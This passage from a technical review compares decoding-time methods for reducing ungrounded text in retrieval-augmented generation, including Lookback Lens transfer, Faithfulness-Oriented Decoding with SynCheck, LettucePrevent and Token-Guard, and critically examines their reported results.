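The large entailment model improved steadily on XSum as chunks got longer, and its 62.1% is the best XSum result in the study. This makes sense because the model's input is text, and a sixteen-token chunk is more likely than a shorter one to contain a whole claim. An operator with enough compute to run a second model might do better with it than with the lookback detector, whose main advantages are that it adds almost no computation of its own and needs only about 1,000 labeled answers.

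### Moving the detector to a larger model

A lookback detector trained on Llama 2 7B has 1,024 weights, one per attention head, so it doesn't fit Llama 2 13B, which has 1,600 heads. Chuang and colleagues therefore ran both models over the same text, written by the 7B model, and used linear regression to predict each of the 7B model's lookback ratios from those of the 13B model. During generation, the regression converts the 13B model's ratios into inputs for the 7B model's detector, which is not retrained.

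The 13B model's scores, including those with a detector trained on its own attention, were:

| Training data and test | Greedy decoding | 13B model's own detector | Detector from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail to XSum | 52.9% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| Natural Questions, training part to test part | 74.0% | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| CNN/Daily Mail to Natural Questions | 74.0% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

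The transferred detector helped when the task stayed the same, but did slightly worse than greedy decoding when both the model and the task changed. Chuang and colleagues attribute the worse result to the larger difference between training and test data. But even the 13B model's own detector gained only 0.8 points when the task changed, so changing the task alone removed most of the benefit.

These differences are small, given that they come from single runs. The transferred detector beat the native one by 0.8 points on Natural Questions, though there is no obvious reason it should be better. The large entailment model, which needs no conversion because it takes only text as input, reached 59.6% on XSum and 74.4% on Natural Questions with the 13B model.

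### Why hidden states failed on XSum

Hidden-state classifiers were surprisingly poor guides on XSum. They had clearly beaten the lookback detector on windows from their training task, but using them to choose chunks on XSum gave results no better than greedy decoding. Chuang and colleagues say the cause was probably distribution shift, meaning that the classifiers had learned features of the training data that don't carry over to new data.

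Some of the evidence supports this. On windows from a new task, the hidden-state classifiers did worse than the lookback detector and little better than guessing. They also lowered faithfulness on MT-Bench, whose conversations look least like the training data.

The results on Natural Questions are harder to explain by distribution shift alone. The training data is news summarization, like XSum, so the shift should have hurt the hidden-state classifiers more on Natural Questions, which is a different task. But they raised the score there by 1.8 to 2.7 points, nearly as much as the lookback detector did. The two tests are scored differently, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

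The large entailment model doesn't fit either. Its AUROC on windows from summaries was only 0.571, about the same as that of the hidden-state classifiers when transferred to another task, but it guided generation best on XSum. A likely reason is that AUROC pools windows from many documents, whereas the program only compares candidates for the same prefix. Suppose a detector gives a grounded chunk 0.4 and an ungrounded one 0.2 for one article, and 0.9 and 0.7 for another. It chooses correctly both times, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the grounded chunk from the first article scores below the ungrounded chunk from the second.

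Conversely, a classifier's AUROC can come from recognizing difficult questions. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) found something like this in lookback features. A detector that used attention to the entire prompt was more accurate than one restricted to the retrieved passages, because of attention to the system prompt and the question. The paper warns that such a detector might learn only that finance questions are more likely to get wrong answers, and recommends the restricted version despite its lower AUROC.

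Hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, so classifiers trained on them may be especially prone to this. If so, they could fail as guides even without distribution shift. One test would be to use the classifiers to guide summaries of new CNN/Daily Mail articles. If they failed there too, a change of dataset couldn't be the cause. Another would be to compute AUROC separately for each set of eight candidates. Chuang and colleagues report neither test, so distribution shift is plausibly part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

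Combining different kinds of evidence may guide the choice better than relying on one. Wu and colleagues got more faithful output when they reranked candidates with SynCheck, their hybrid detector, than when they reranked by entailment or likelihood alone.

### Retests and successors

These results date from 2024, and Llama 2 came out in 2023. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), presents the same experiments without adding newer models. Current models make fewer errors of this kind, so the gain could well be smaller for them.

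Other researchers have retested the detector, with mixed results. *AggTruth* (2025) calls it the state of the art for scoring windows of text during generation and says it generalizes well to new tasks. But it notes that the lookback ratio covers the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the question, which may make the ratio less robust when these change.

*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports weaker results. It used the original code to train the detector for Llama 3 8B and measured F1 for finding the ungrounded parts of a response. With eight-token windows, F1 was 20.5 (out of 100) in question answering and close to zero in data-to-text writing and summarization. Ungrounded text is rare, and the detector had learned to label nearly everything as grounded.

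This is a serious problem for a system that flags text or rejects it below a threshold, but it is weaker evidence of a problem in choosing among candidates. A detector that scores grounded chunks at 0.99 and ungrounded ones at 0.95 has an F1 of zero with a cut-off of 0.5, but it picks the right chunk every time. F1 doesn't measure whether the detector for Llama 3 still ranked candidates well.

Some newer methods still use a guide but intervene differently. Chuang and colleagues suggested that adjusting attention directly might be faster than sampling eight chunks. *COMPASS* (2025) does this with a feedback controller like those in thermostats and cruise control. It monitors how much the model relies on the context and strengthens or weakens individual attention heads at each token, so the model writes the answer only once. The paper describes its results as competitive with Lookback Lens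 Guided Decoding and suggests the two could be combined.

Entailment models handle unfinished text poorly, so *PrefixNLI* (2025) trains one on partial texts and uses it to score candidate tokens while Llama 3 models summarize articles from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Because the entailment model reads the text itself, it can compare candidates that differ by a single token.

*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* also uses this procedure, but for mathematics rather than groundedness. A small model samples several candidate chunks of a solution, and a larger model keeps the one to which it assigns the highest likelihood. This was more accurate than a majority vote over complete solutions. For retrieved documents, however, replacing a groundedness score with the larger model's likelihood would be risky, because the likelihood is also higher for statements the model learned in training.

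### When every candidate is ungrounded

The detector can only choose from what the model samples. If none of the eight candidates is grounded, the program appends an ungrounded one anyway, and Chuang and colleagues list this as a limitation. If each sampled chunk has a probability p of being grounded, independently of the others, then

P(at least one of k candidates is grounded) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sampled chunk independently has probability p of being grounded, the chance that at least one of eight is grounded is 94% when p = 0.3, but only 34% when p = 0.05. The detector still has to pick a grounded chunk out of the eight.

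How often this happens depends on the kind of error. If the model gives similar probabilities to several answers, for instance because two dates in the document are equally plausible, the samples will vary and some will probably be right. Wan and colleagues found that beam search candidates often include more faithful summaries than the one the model ranks first. But if the model has misread a table, or its training strongly favors a different answer, p may be close to zero, and all eight candidates will contain the same error in slightly different words.

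The program can also create the problem itself, because it never revises a chunk after appending it. Suppose it had accepted a chunk ending in "Beyoncé earned an estimated". Those words contain no false figure, so a detector could reasonably score them highly. But nearly every natural continuation supplies an amount, and the article doesn't give one. Sampling more candidates at that point would mostly produce more invented amounts. To avoid them, the program would have to delete the words that led to them.

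## Backtracking and searching sentence by sentence

Backtracking means deleting the latest text and generating again from an earlier point. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can help, using the example of a document in which someone describes living with their dog. The model begins its summary with "I live", and the most probable next word is "in". It then has to name a place, but the document doesn't mention one, so it invents "New York". If the program deletes "in" and tries "with", the model can end the sentence with "my dog", which the document supports.

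Their program looks for such dead ends by checking the probability of each new token. If the probability is below a threshold, the program deletes the token and tries another. If no alternative passes, it also deletes the previous token, and so on. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) had already added backtracking to beam search in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, and their program could return nothing if it found no supported summary.

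Wu and colleagues developed Faithfulness-Oriented Decoding (FOD), a method for retrieval-augmented generation that backtracks by whole sentences. It relies on SynCheck, their hybrid detector.

### The two stages

FOD begins with greedy decoding. SynCheck scores each sentence between 0 and 1 as soon as it is complete, and the program keeps the sentence if the score is at least 0.7. If every sentence passes, the user gets the ordinary greedy answer. At the first score below 0.7, the program deletes that sentence and writes the rest of the answer by beam search:

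1. For each partial answer (a beam), the model samples several possible next sentences.
2. The program discards every sentence that scores below 0.85.
3. It adds each remaining sentence to its beam, averages the scores of all the sentences in each new beam, and keeps the two beams with the highest averages.
4. It repeats these steps until a beam reaches the end of its answer or no new sentence passes. It then returns the beam with the highest average.

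The program samples six sentences per step, three for each of its two beams. According to the published algorithm, it samples only three at the first step, when there is one beam.

Because the search has a higher threshold than the greedy stage, the program keeps a sentence that scores 0.8 if the model writes it before the first low score but discards it if the model writes it afterwards. The program also goes back only one sentence, so it can't remove an earlier sentence that has committed the model to something the documents can't support, such as "She was famous for two inventions".

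The search can also leave an answer incomplete. If none of the sampled sentences passes, the answer ends there, and if this happens at the first sentence, the answer is empty. The search also stops as soon as one beam finishes, so the program may return an unfinished one. Larger beam sizes generally produced less informative answers, perhaps because one of the beams then finishes sooner.

*Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes a more gradual way to backtrack, for models that write about images. The program first returns to the last point where the model was confident. If several new attempts fail, it goes back to the last sentence boundary and tries again from there. If those attempts also fail, it outputs the answer with a warning that it contains an uncorrected error. FOD's algorithm gives no such warning when an answer ends early.

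### An example with SynCheck's scores

Wu and colleagues show the scores for Llama 2 7B Chat's answer to the question "Who is Blanca Errázuriz?" The retrieved passages describe a Chilean socialite who shot her former husband, John de Saulles, in 1917 and was acquitted.

| Content of the sentence | SynCheck score |
|---|---|
| Chilean socialite, once married to the football player and businessman John de Saulles | 0.954 |
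| Born in Viña del Mar in 1894; known for her beauty and for marrying de Saulles, 15 years older | 0.033 |
| Shot de Saulles in 1917 in a dispute about their son; acquitted after a sensational trial | 0.912 |
| Known for her friendship with Rudolph Valentino and her influential family of Basque descent | 0.654 |

The low score for the second sentence looks right. The passages support her place and year of birth, but in the two that the example prints, the woman known for her beauty is her mother, and neither passage mentions an age difference. (The example leaves out eight other documents.)

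FOD would keep the first sentence and delete the second. It would never reach the other two, because the model wrote them to follow the deleted sentence. The score of 0.912 shows that the model could return to supported material after an error, and the search depends on its ability to do this.

The following continuation and its scores are invented for illustration. Suppose the model samples three sentences, one about her birth (0.95), one about the shooting (0.93) and one about Valentino (0.60). The program discards the third. The two beams have averages of (0.954 + 0.95)/2 = 0.952 and (0.954 + 0.93)/2 = 0.942, so the beam with the birth sentence ranks first.

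At the next step, suppose the best continuation of the birth beam scores 0.86, and the shooting beam continues with a sentence about the acquittal that scores 0.96. The averages become 0.921 and 0.948, so the shooting beam now ranks first. With a single beam, the program would have dropped the shooting beam one step earlier. If the answer ended here, it would have a higher average score than the single-beam answer but wouldn't mention her birth.

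### Six tasks and two models

Wu and colleagues tested FOD with Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct and used the same thresholds throughout. Three of the six tasks come from RAGTruth: question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing. The other three ask for biographies:

- **FActScore:** The model writes about people from an existing benchmark for biographies.
- **Famous people:** The model writes about 100 well-known people, such as Plato and Adele, using paragraphs from Wikipedia.
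- **Swapped documents:** The model writes about the same 100 people, but each one's documents describe someone else, with the names replaced. If the documents about Adele now carry Plato's name, a grounded biography of Plato will describe her career. This tests whether the model follows the documents against its own knowledge.

A model splits each answer into propositions (single checkable statements), and an automatic fact-checker compares each proposition with the retrieved documents. The tables show the percentage of propositions that the fact-checker classified as supported. Empty answers and refusals don't count towards this percentage.

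Wu and colleagues compared FOD with greedy decoding and three other methods. Context-aware decoding amplifies the effect of the documents on the next-token probabilities. Abstention withholds the whole answer if any sentence scores below 0.7. Reranking samples six complete answers and returns the one with the highest average SynCheck score. They also tested backtracking alone, which returns the text before the first low-scoring sentence without continuing it.

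Results for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Method | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text | FActScore | Famous people | Swapped documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 62.8 | 71.6 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 71.0 | 75.5 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 61.1 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| Abstention | 63.9 | 71.2 | 42.2 | 50.9 | 80.9 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Reranking | 74.5 | 75.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 60.4 |
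| Backtracking alone | 73.7 | 74.4 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Full FOD | 76.8 | 77.0 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 87.0 | 73.5 | 69.7 |

Results for Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Method | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text | FActScore | Famous people | Swapped documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 72.5 | 73.7 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 61.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 75.9 | 79.9 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
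| Abstention | 70.1 | 75.7 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Reranking | 73.7 | 80.2 | 45.7 | 39.5 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Backtracking alone | 78.1 | 79.0 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Full FOD | 84.6 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 66.8 |

Full FOD beat greedy decoding in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Wu and colleagues report a 12% improvement, which is a relative figure. Averaged over both models, the share of supported propositions rose from about 61% to 68%, or 7 percentage points.

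With Llama, the lead over context-aware decoding averages about 25 points on the biographies but only 4.5 points on the RAGTruth tasks. Context-aware decoding also made Llama's biographies of famous people more than twice as long, which gave the model many more chances to add unsupported details. When Liu and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on summaries by Flan-T5, an older model, it raised AlignScore when the model sampled its text but lowered it with greedy decoding.

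The absolute percentages are probably too low. RAGTruth's annotators found no error in about 91% of the sentences in Llama's question-answering responses, but the automatic fact-checker accepted only 63% of the propositions in its greedy answers. For data-to-text writing, the figures were 81% and 44%. The two sets of responses were different, but the proposition figures should if anything be higher, since a sentence with one error usually contains other propositions that are fine. The fact-checker evidently rejects a lot of text that people would accept, so its figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much of an answer is grounded.

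### Most of the gain comes from stopping

Backtracking alone cuts the answer off before the first sentence the detector flags and doesn't try again, so the user also loses whatever would have followed. It produced 7.3 of Llama's 9.0 points of improvement. With Mistral, it raised the average by 6.9 points, but adding the search reduced the gain to 4.9.

Some of this gain may come from keeping only the beginning of each answer, regardless of the detector's score. In two of RAGTruth's three tasks, ungrounded spans cluster towards the end of the answer, so a program that kept only the first two sentences of every answer might also raise the percentage.

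The abstention results support the same conclusion. Llama's answers in which every sentence passed scored only slightly higher than greedy answers overall (61.3% compared with 60.7%). Backtracking alone scored 68.0%, and it presumably returns those same answers plus the openings of the ones that failed. If so, those openings must have been better supported than the complete answers that passed every check.

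To control for length, Wu and colleagues compared only the first few sentences of Llama's answers, using different cut-offs. FOD did better than greedy and context-aware decoding on all six tasks. This is good evidence that the detector helps in ways other than shortening answers. However, the comparison controls less well for length at higher cut-offs, because FOD answers that end before the cut-off are presumably scored at their shorter length.

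The search stage did worst with Mistral on the FActScore biographies, where full FOD scored 43.9%, compared with 48.2% for greedy decoding and 51.0% for backtracking alone. Longer biographies can't explain the whole drop from 51.0%, because the search raised the average length only from 8.2 to 8.5 propositions.

The treatment of empty answers may explain much of the rest. If the model's first sentence fails, backtracking alone returns nothing, and the biography is left out of the percentage. Full FOD may find another first sentence that passes, so the biography counts. These biographies are probably harder, so including them lowers the average. Leaving out empty answers also makes abstention look better, since it refuses the most answers.

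With Mistral's data-to-text answers, the problem seems to be the text that the search added. The search raised the average number of propositions from 4.7 to 13.6, but the supported share fell from 60.3% to 44.0%. This means there were roughly 2.8 supported propositions before the search and 6.0 after it, so only about 35% of the added propositions were supported, even though every added sentence had scored at least 0.85. In Mistral's ordinary greedy text, 43.1% of propositions were supported.

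### Why the same detector gained little on complete answers

Reranking used SynCheck on the same number of samples but scored slightly below greedy decoding on average, with clear gains on some tasks and clear losses on others. With Llama, it raised the score on question answering from 62.8% to 74.5%, close to FOD's 76.8%, but lowered the score on biographies of famous people from 76.6% to 62.1%.

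Sampling probably accounts for part of the losses. Reranking chooses among randomly sampled answers, whereas FOD starts with greedy text and samples only after a low score. Liu and colleagues found that, with Flan-T5 on three summarization datasets, AlignScore fell from 0.765, 0.723 and 0.840 with greedy decoding to 0.636, 0.545 and 0.706 with nucleus sampling. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for picking one of the six answers at random, so SynCheck may have recovered much of what sampling lost.

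Every sentence of a complete answer also has to be grounded. Suppose each sentence has an 80% chance of being grounded, independently of the others. A ten-sentence answer then has only an 11% chance of being fully grounded (0.8^10), and the chance that at least one of six such answers is fully grounded is 49%. If a program instead samples three candidates for each sentence, the chance that at least one is grounded is 99.2% at each step, or about 92% over ten steps. This takes 30 sentences, compared with 60 for the six complete answers. The calculation assumes a perfect detector and a model that can always recover, so the real advantage is smaller.

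Averaging can also hide a bad sentence. An answer with nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 averages 0.86, so reranking would choose it over an answer whose ten sentences all score 0.85. FOD would stop at the sentence that scored 0.05.

*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) argues that when a model is too confident in a wrong word, sampling many complete answers tends to repeat the error. The paper recommends finding and changing the few critical tokens instead. Sampling single sentences has the same weakness, but FOD can at least end the answer.

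A further comparison with Llama on four tasks suggests that the way a program uses the score matters more than modest improvements to the detector:

| Method | Supported propositions, average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 59.7% |
| Reranking by likelihood | 60.0% |
| Reranking by AlignScore | 61.9% |
| Reranking by SynCheck | 63.5% |
| Full FOD with SynCheck | 70.1% |

(The paper labels one of the four tasks "biographies of famous people", but the percentages match the swapped-documents task, so the greedy average here uses that task.) Replacing AlignScore with SynCheck added 1.6 points, while moving from reranking to FOD added 6.6. But unlike reranking, FOD can shorten an answer. A fairer test would rerank complete answers, then cut off the top one before its first low-scoring sentence. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the 6.6 points comes from checking during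 writing.

### What the thresholds guarantee

Wu and colleagues say that methods like context-aware decoding cannot guarantee a basic level of faithfulness, whereas FOD offers a way to "bound the minimum sentence-level faithfulness". Its thresholds ensure that every sentence in the output has a SynCheck score of at least 0.7, or at least 0.85 if it comes from the search. But they limit only the detector's score, so an ungrounded sentence still passes if SynCheck wrongly scores it high enough.

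Their printed examples include sentences that seem to do this. In a description of a restaurant, Llama wrote that some customers had complained of incorrect orders and rude staff, and SynCheck gave the sentence 0.801. The business record, as printed, contains a single review, which is full of praise. Unless the example leaves out other reviews, the complaints are invented, yet their score is above the greedy stage's threshold. (In this particular answer, FOD would already have turned back at an earlier sentence, about opening hours, which scored 0.594.)

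In another example, the documents say that some states give all their delegates to the winning candidate while others divide them in proportion to the vote. Llama answered that Republicans use a proportional method. The answer scored 0.849, high enough to pass in the greedy stage but 0.001 too low for the search.

The effect of a given threshold also varies by task. RAGTruth's annotators accepted about 92% of the sentences in Mistral's question-answering responses and about 91% of those in Llama's summaries. But cutting each response off at the first score below 0.7 removed around 82% of the propositions from Mistral's answers and 11% from Llama's summaries. These two figures should be much closer if 0.7 meant the same level of groundedness in both tasks.

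Even if a detector's error rates are fixed, the sentences that pass its threshold are less reliable when the model writes more ungrounded ones. Suppose 80% of grounded sentences and 15% of ungrounded ones score above a threshold of 0.85. If 80% of the sentences sampled from the model are grounded, about 96% of those that pass are grounded. If only 30% are grounded, the figure falls to about 70%.

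Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from labeled examples, comes closer to a guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that filters finished answers. For each labeled answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. It then picks one of these thresholds based on the permitted error rate. With 99 labeled answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, it picks the 90th lowest. A new answer filtered at that threshold has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim.

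*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the 90% is the chance that the whole filtered answer is correct, not the share of correct claims within each answer. The guarantee also requires correct labels and new questions that resemble the labeled ones. Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the data changed or contained distractors. Under strict settings, the filter often left nothing useful, and an empty answer counts as correct.

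FOD couldn't adopt this method unchanged. When a program filters a finished answer, raising the threshold can only remove claims. In FOD, a higher threshold also changes where the program backtracks and what the model writes next, so it can introduce errors that a lower threshold would have avoided. An operator would have to run all of FOD on labeled questions at each threshold and measure the errors in the answers it returns. The statistical argument would also have to allow for an error rate that sometimes rises with the threshold.

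## Intervening on single tokens

FOD can reject a sentence only after the model has finished it, even if the errors began with a single wrong date. A program can also intervene while the model is generating the date, either by lowering the probabilities of particular tokens or by changing how the model computes those probabilities.

Reordering the most likely tokens helps only if they include one that the supplied text supports. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, which introduces the DAGCD method, examined questions that a model answered wrongly although the supplied text contained the answer. In 66% of these cases, the correct token was among the ten most probable at the first step, so reordering those ten could have corrected the start of the answer. When the model had no text to draw on, the correct token was among the top ten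 in 26% of cases.

### Penalizing candidate tokens

Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien, built a system that checks the leading tokens at each step. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026) gives a shorter account of the system, which works as follows:

1. The model computes its logits, and the program picks out the k most probable tokens.
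2. A detector compares each of these tokens, in its place after the text so far, with the source documents.
3. The program subtracts a large amount from the logit of every token that the detector flags.
4. The decoding rule picks a token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose a leaflet says that a museum opened in 1962, but the model's logits are 2.0 for "1926" and 1.8 for "1962". If the detector flags only "1926", a penalty of 10 lowers its logit to −8.0, and greedy decoding picks "1962".

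LettucePrevent's detectors are external, which makes them a useful comparison for detectors that use internal signals. A lookback detector would give "1926" and "1962" the same score at this point, whereas a detector that takes text as input can score them differently. Hidden states also differ between the two, but only after the model has processed each token separately, which takes one extra computation per candidate. LettucePrevent evaluates the candidates with a much smaller model, which has 68 million parameters.

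To save time, the program skips the check when the most probable token has a probability above a set value, the skip threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the program adds a token with a probability of 0.95 without checking it. At a threshold of 1, the detector runs at every step. Skipping the check relies on high-probability tokens usually being grounded. But a model that learned an outdated fact very well may write it with near certainty, and the detector then doesn't score it.

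### Why the detector is causal

In a causal model, the result for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. LettuceDetect, an earlier detector, is bidirectional, so its result for a word can also depend on the words that follow. It was trained on complete answers, so unfinished text is unlike its training data.

A causal detector ignores later words, so one pass over a complete answer trains it on every partial answer within that text.

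However, the training labels come from finished answers. Beccard trained the detector on RAGTruth, whose annotators could see the whole response when they marked errors. In the ultrasound example, the response gave weeks 20 to 32 instead of 24 to 30. If a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) separates the digits, the first "2" falls inside the marked error, although "24" was still possible at that point. A detector trained on this label may learn to penalize a digit that could have led to the right number. According to the Hugging Face article, no known corpus for retrieval-augmented generation has labels for partial answers.

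### A rule for numbers

The simplest detector in LettucePrevent has no trained parameters. It rejects any number in digits that does not appear in the source. Beccard tested it on 942 summarization prompts from RAGTruth, with three models:

| Model | Unsupported numbers, ordinary decoding | Unsupported numbers, with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 66.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | 86.0% |
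| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 25 | 64.8% |

The reductions are large, but the errors were already uncommon. With Qwen, the rule prevented one error for every 21 summaries. The table also leaves out numbers written as words. The rule blocks "12" but permits "twelve", and some models did use words instead. With both forms counted, errors fell by between 51.9% (Qwen) and 64.8% (Mistral).

The rule should have blocked every unsupported number, but around two dozen per model remained. According to the Hugging Face article, the most likely reason is beam search. The program extended four partial texts in parallel, so a penalized token could return through a competing text. A skip threshold below 1 would also let some wrong numbers through.

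The rule checks whether a number occurs in the source but not what it refers to. In the article's example, the source gives revenue as 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022. The rule would accept the false statement that revenue in 2022 was 2400 million, because "2400" is in the source. But it would reject the correct increase of 700 million, or 29%, because neither number is. It therefore suits tasks that copy figures from documents and is a poor fit for financial analysis. The evaluation also seems to count errors by the same criterion as the rule. If so, suppressing a correctly computed number would count as a success.

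### The trained detector

Most ungrounded text contains no number, so LettucePrevent also has a neural detector for unsupported claims in general. In a simulation of live use on 450 RAGTruth prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.39 on ungrounded tokens. LettuceDetect scored 0.36, and another existing detector, the same size as the new one, scored 0.29. The causal design evidently helps, but the detector is still weak and found only 44% of the ungrounded tokens. If that figure and the F1 come from the same cut-off, only about 35% of its flags were correct. The rest would penalise acceptable tokens and push the model towards less probable words.

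Beccard then used the detector during generation on the same 450 prompts, with an automatic detector counting the ungrounded spans in the results:

| Model | Skip threshold | Decoding | Spans, ordinary | Spans, with detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | Greedy | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | Beam search | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | Beam search | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% |

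Only the change for Llama 2 was statistically significant. It amounts to a drop from 6.3 spans per response to 4.6.

The Hugging Face article attributes the difference to tokenizers. The detector was trained on text split by the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. If another model splits words differently, the detector may score fragments that were not in its training data. According to the article, Llama 2 splits text at the same points as Llama 3.1, but the other two models do not.

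That explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, so a close match between them would be surprising. Mistral 7B also has a vocabulary of 32,000, so one would expect it to behave more like Llama 2 than it did. The settings also differed, since the program checked every step with Llama 2 but skipped most of the confident steps with Mistral. Llama 2 also had the most errors to remove.

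The skip thresholds may not explain the result either. Beccard chose them in an earlier search over several values, so checking every step may have brought Mistral and Qwen no benefit. Running all three models with identical settings would help settle the question, as would retraining the detector with Mistral's tokenizer.

### Token-Guard's score

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, score candidate tokens with the model's own hidden states and probabilities. Their method needs no trained detector. For each candidate, the program takes the hidden state from the second-to-last layer, h, and compares it with the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far:

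score = λ × cosine(h, average of accepted tokens) + (1 − λ) × P(token)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the model has written nothing, so the average hidden state of the input takes the place of the accepted tokens. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and require a score of at least 0.4.

The formula directly compares a token with the passages only at the first step. The cosine measures how closely a token resembles the preceding text, and the probability is the one the model assigns to that token. Suppose "1962" and "1926" both have a cosine of 0.8, since both are years in the same sentence, and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.55. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.70, so "1926", the wrong year, passes and ranks higher.

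The cut-off is lenient too. Any token with a cosine above 0.67 passes regardless of its probability, because 0.6 × 0.67 is already 0.4. A token the model is completely sure of passes unless its cosine is negative. The printed selection rule treats all passing tokens as equal, so it doesn't specify which one the program keeps. Presumably the program keeps the highest-scoring one.

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment, which gets its own score:

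segment score = 0.5 × token scores + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × alignment

Consistency is higher when neighboring tokens have similar hidden states. Alignment is the cosine between the segment's average hidden state and that of the input. Of the three parts, only alignment compares the segment directly with the source material, and it has the smallest weight. The program keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For segments in between, it finds the lowest-scoring token, has the model rewrite that token and its two neighbors, and scores the segment again, up to three times.

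Finally, the program groups similar segments, picks a representative from each group, and joins these into an answer. It scores the answer for factual consistency and logical coherence, then combines the two scores. If the combined score is still below 0.7 after two rounds, the program returns "cannot answer".

The formula for factual consistency can't be correct as printed. It takes a weighted average of the segment scores and then divides by the number of segments again, so with five segments the result can't exceed 0.2. The combined score can't exceed the lower of its two parts, so the program would reject every answer. The code that produced the results must have used a different formula.

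### What the proposition assumes

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that checking tokens in this way "reduces expected hallucination of generated sequences". The proof gives each token a value F between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be wrong, and changes the probabilities accordingly:

new P(token) ∝ P(token) × exp(−γ × F(token))

Here the positive number γ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ is 1 and two equally probable tokens have F values of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty lowers the probability of the worse token from 50% to 35% and the expected value of F from 0.50 to 0.41.

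The arithmetic is right, but it works for any F. If F were the length of a token, the same formula would make shorter tokens more likely. The result applies to errors only if F measures the chance of an error, which the proof assumes.

Token-Guard's actual score does not fit this assumption. In the proof, a high F marks a probable error, but the program keeps tokens with high scores, so putting the actual score into the formula would penalize the tokens that Token-Guard prefers. The program also uses a cut-off rather than this formula. The case for the method therefore depends entirely on its experiments.

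### Token-Guard's results

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven question sets, including one from RAGTruth. Their main measure is the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, scored as an F1 from 0 to 100. This F1 differs from the one used for detectors. Guided decoding, a beam search in which the model evaluates its own reasoning steps, was the strongest on average of the four other decoding methods in the main comparison.

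| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, RAGTruth | Llama 3.1 8B, average of seven | Qwen3 8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3 8B, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 14.7 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Guided decoding | 22.2 | 34.7 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 43.9 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 54.0 |

The gains are large, especially for Llama. Token-Guard's 16.3-point lead over guided decoding is a relative improvement of 47%, not 16.3% as the paper states. The gains don't carry over to every model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, Token-Guard scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, below the same four methods, which scored between 21.7 and 32.7. A separate comparison with Llama 3.1 8B included Self-RAG, in which the model retrieves passages and critiques its own text. Self-RAG averaged 51.8 over the seven sets, slightly above Token-Guard, though it scored only 32.9 on RAGTruth.

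Token-Guard's improvement comes from both scoring tokens and giving the model special instructions for each dataset, such as to use only numbers and names from the passage. With Llama 3.1 8B on RAGTruth, removing these instructions lowered the score from 43.9 to 32.5, and removing the token scores instead lowered it to 27.1. The token scores mattered most, but even without them the system did better than guided decoding. If the other methods ran without the special instructions, part of Token-Guard's lead comes from better prompting.

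Overlap with a reference answer is also a poor measure of groundedness. In one example, the question was which genus of moth in the world's seventh-largest country contains only one species. The passage names the genus *Indogrammodes*, and Token-Guard gave that answer. The reference answer is the family, "Crambidae", so a correct and grounded answer counted as a failure. A long answer can also share most of its words with the reference and still contain an invented detail.

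In another failure, Token-Guard was given a passage that put the share of Buddhists in Greater Manchester at 0.2% and that of Sikhs at 0.1%. Asked for the least prominent religion, it answered "Buddhist". Both words fit the sentence equally well, so the token score's comparison with the preceding text doesn't help choose between them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that checking tokens cannot fully resolve such small numerical differences.

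### Changing the model's computation

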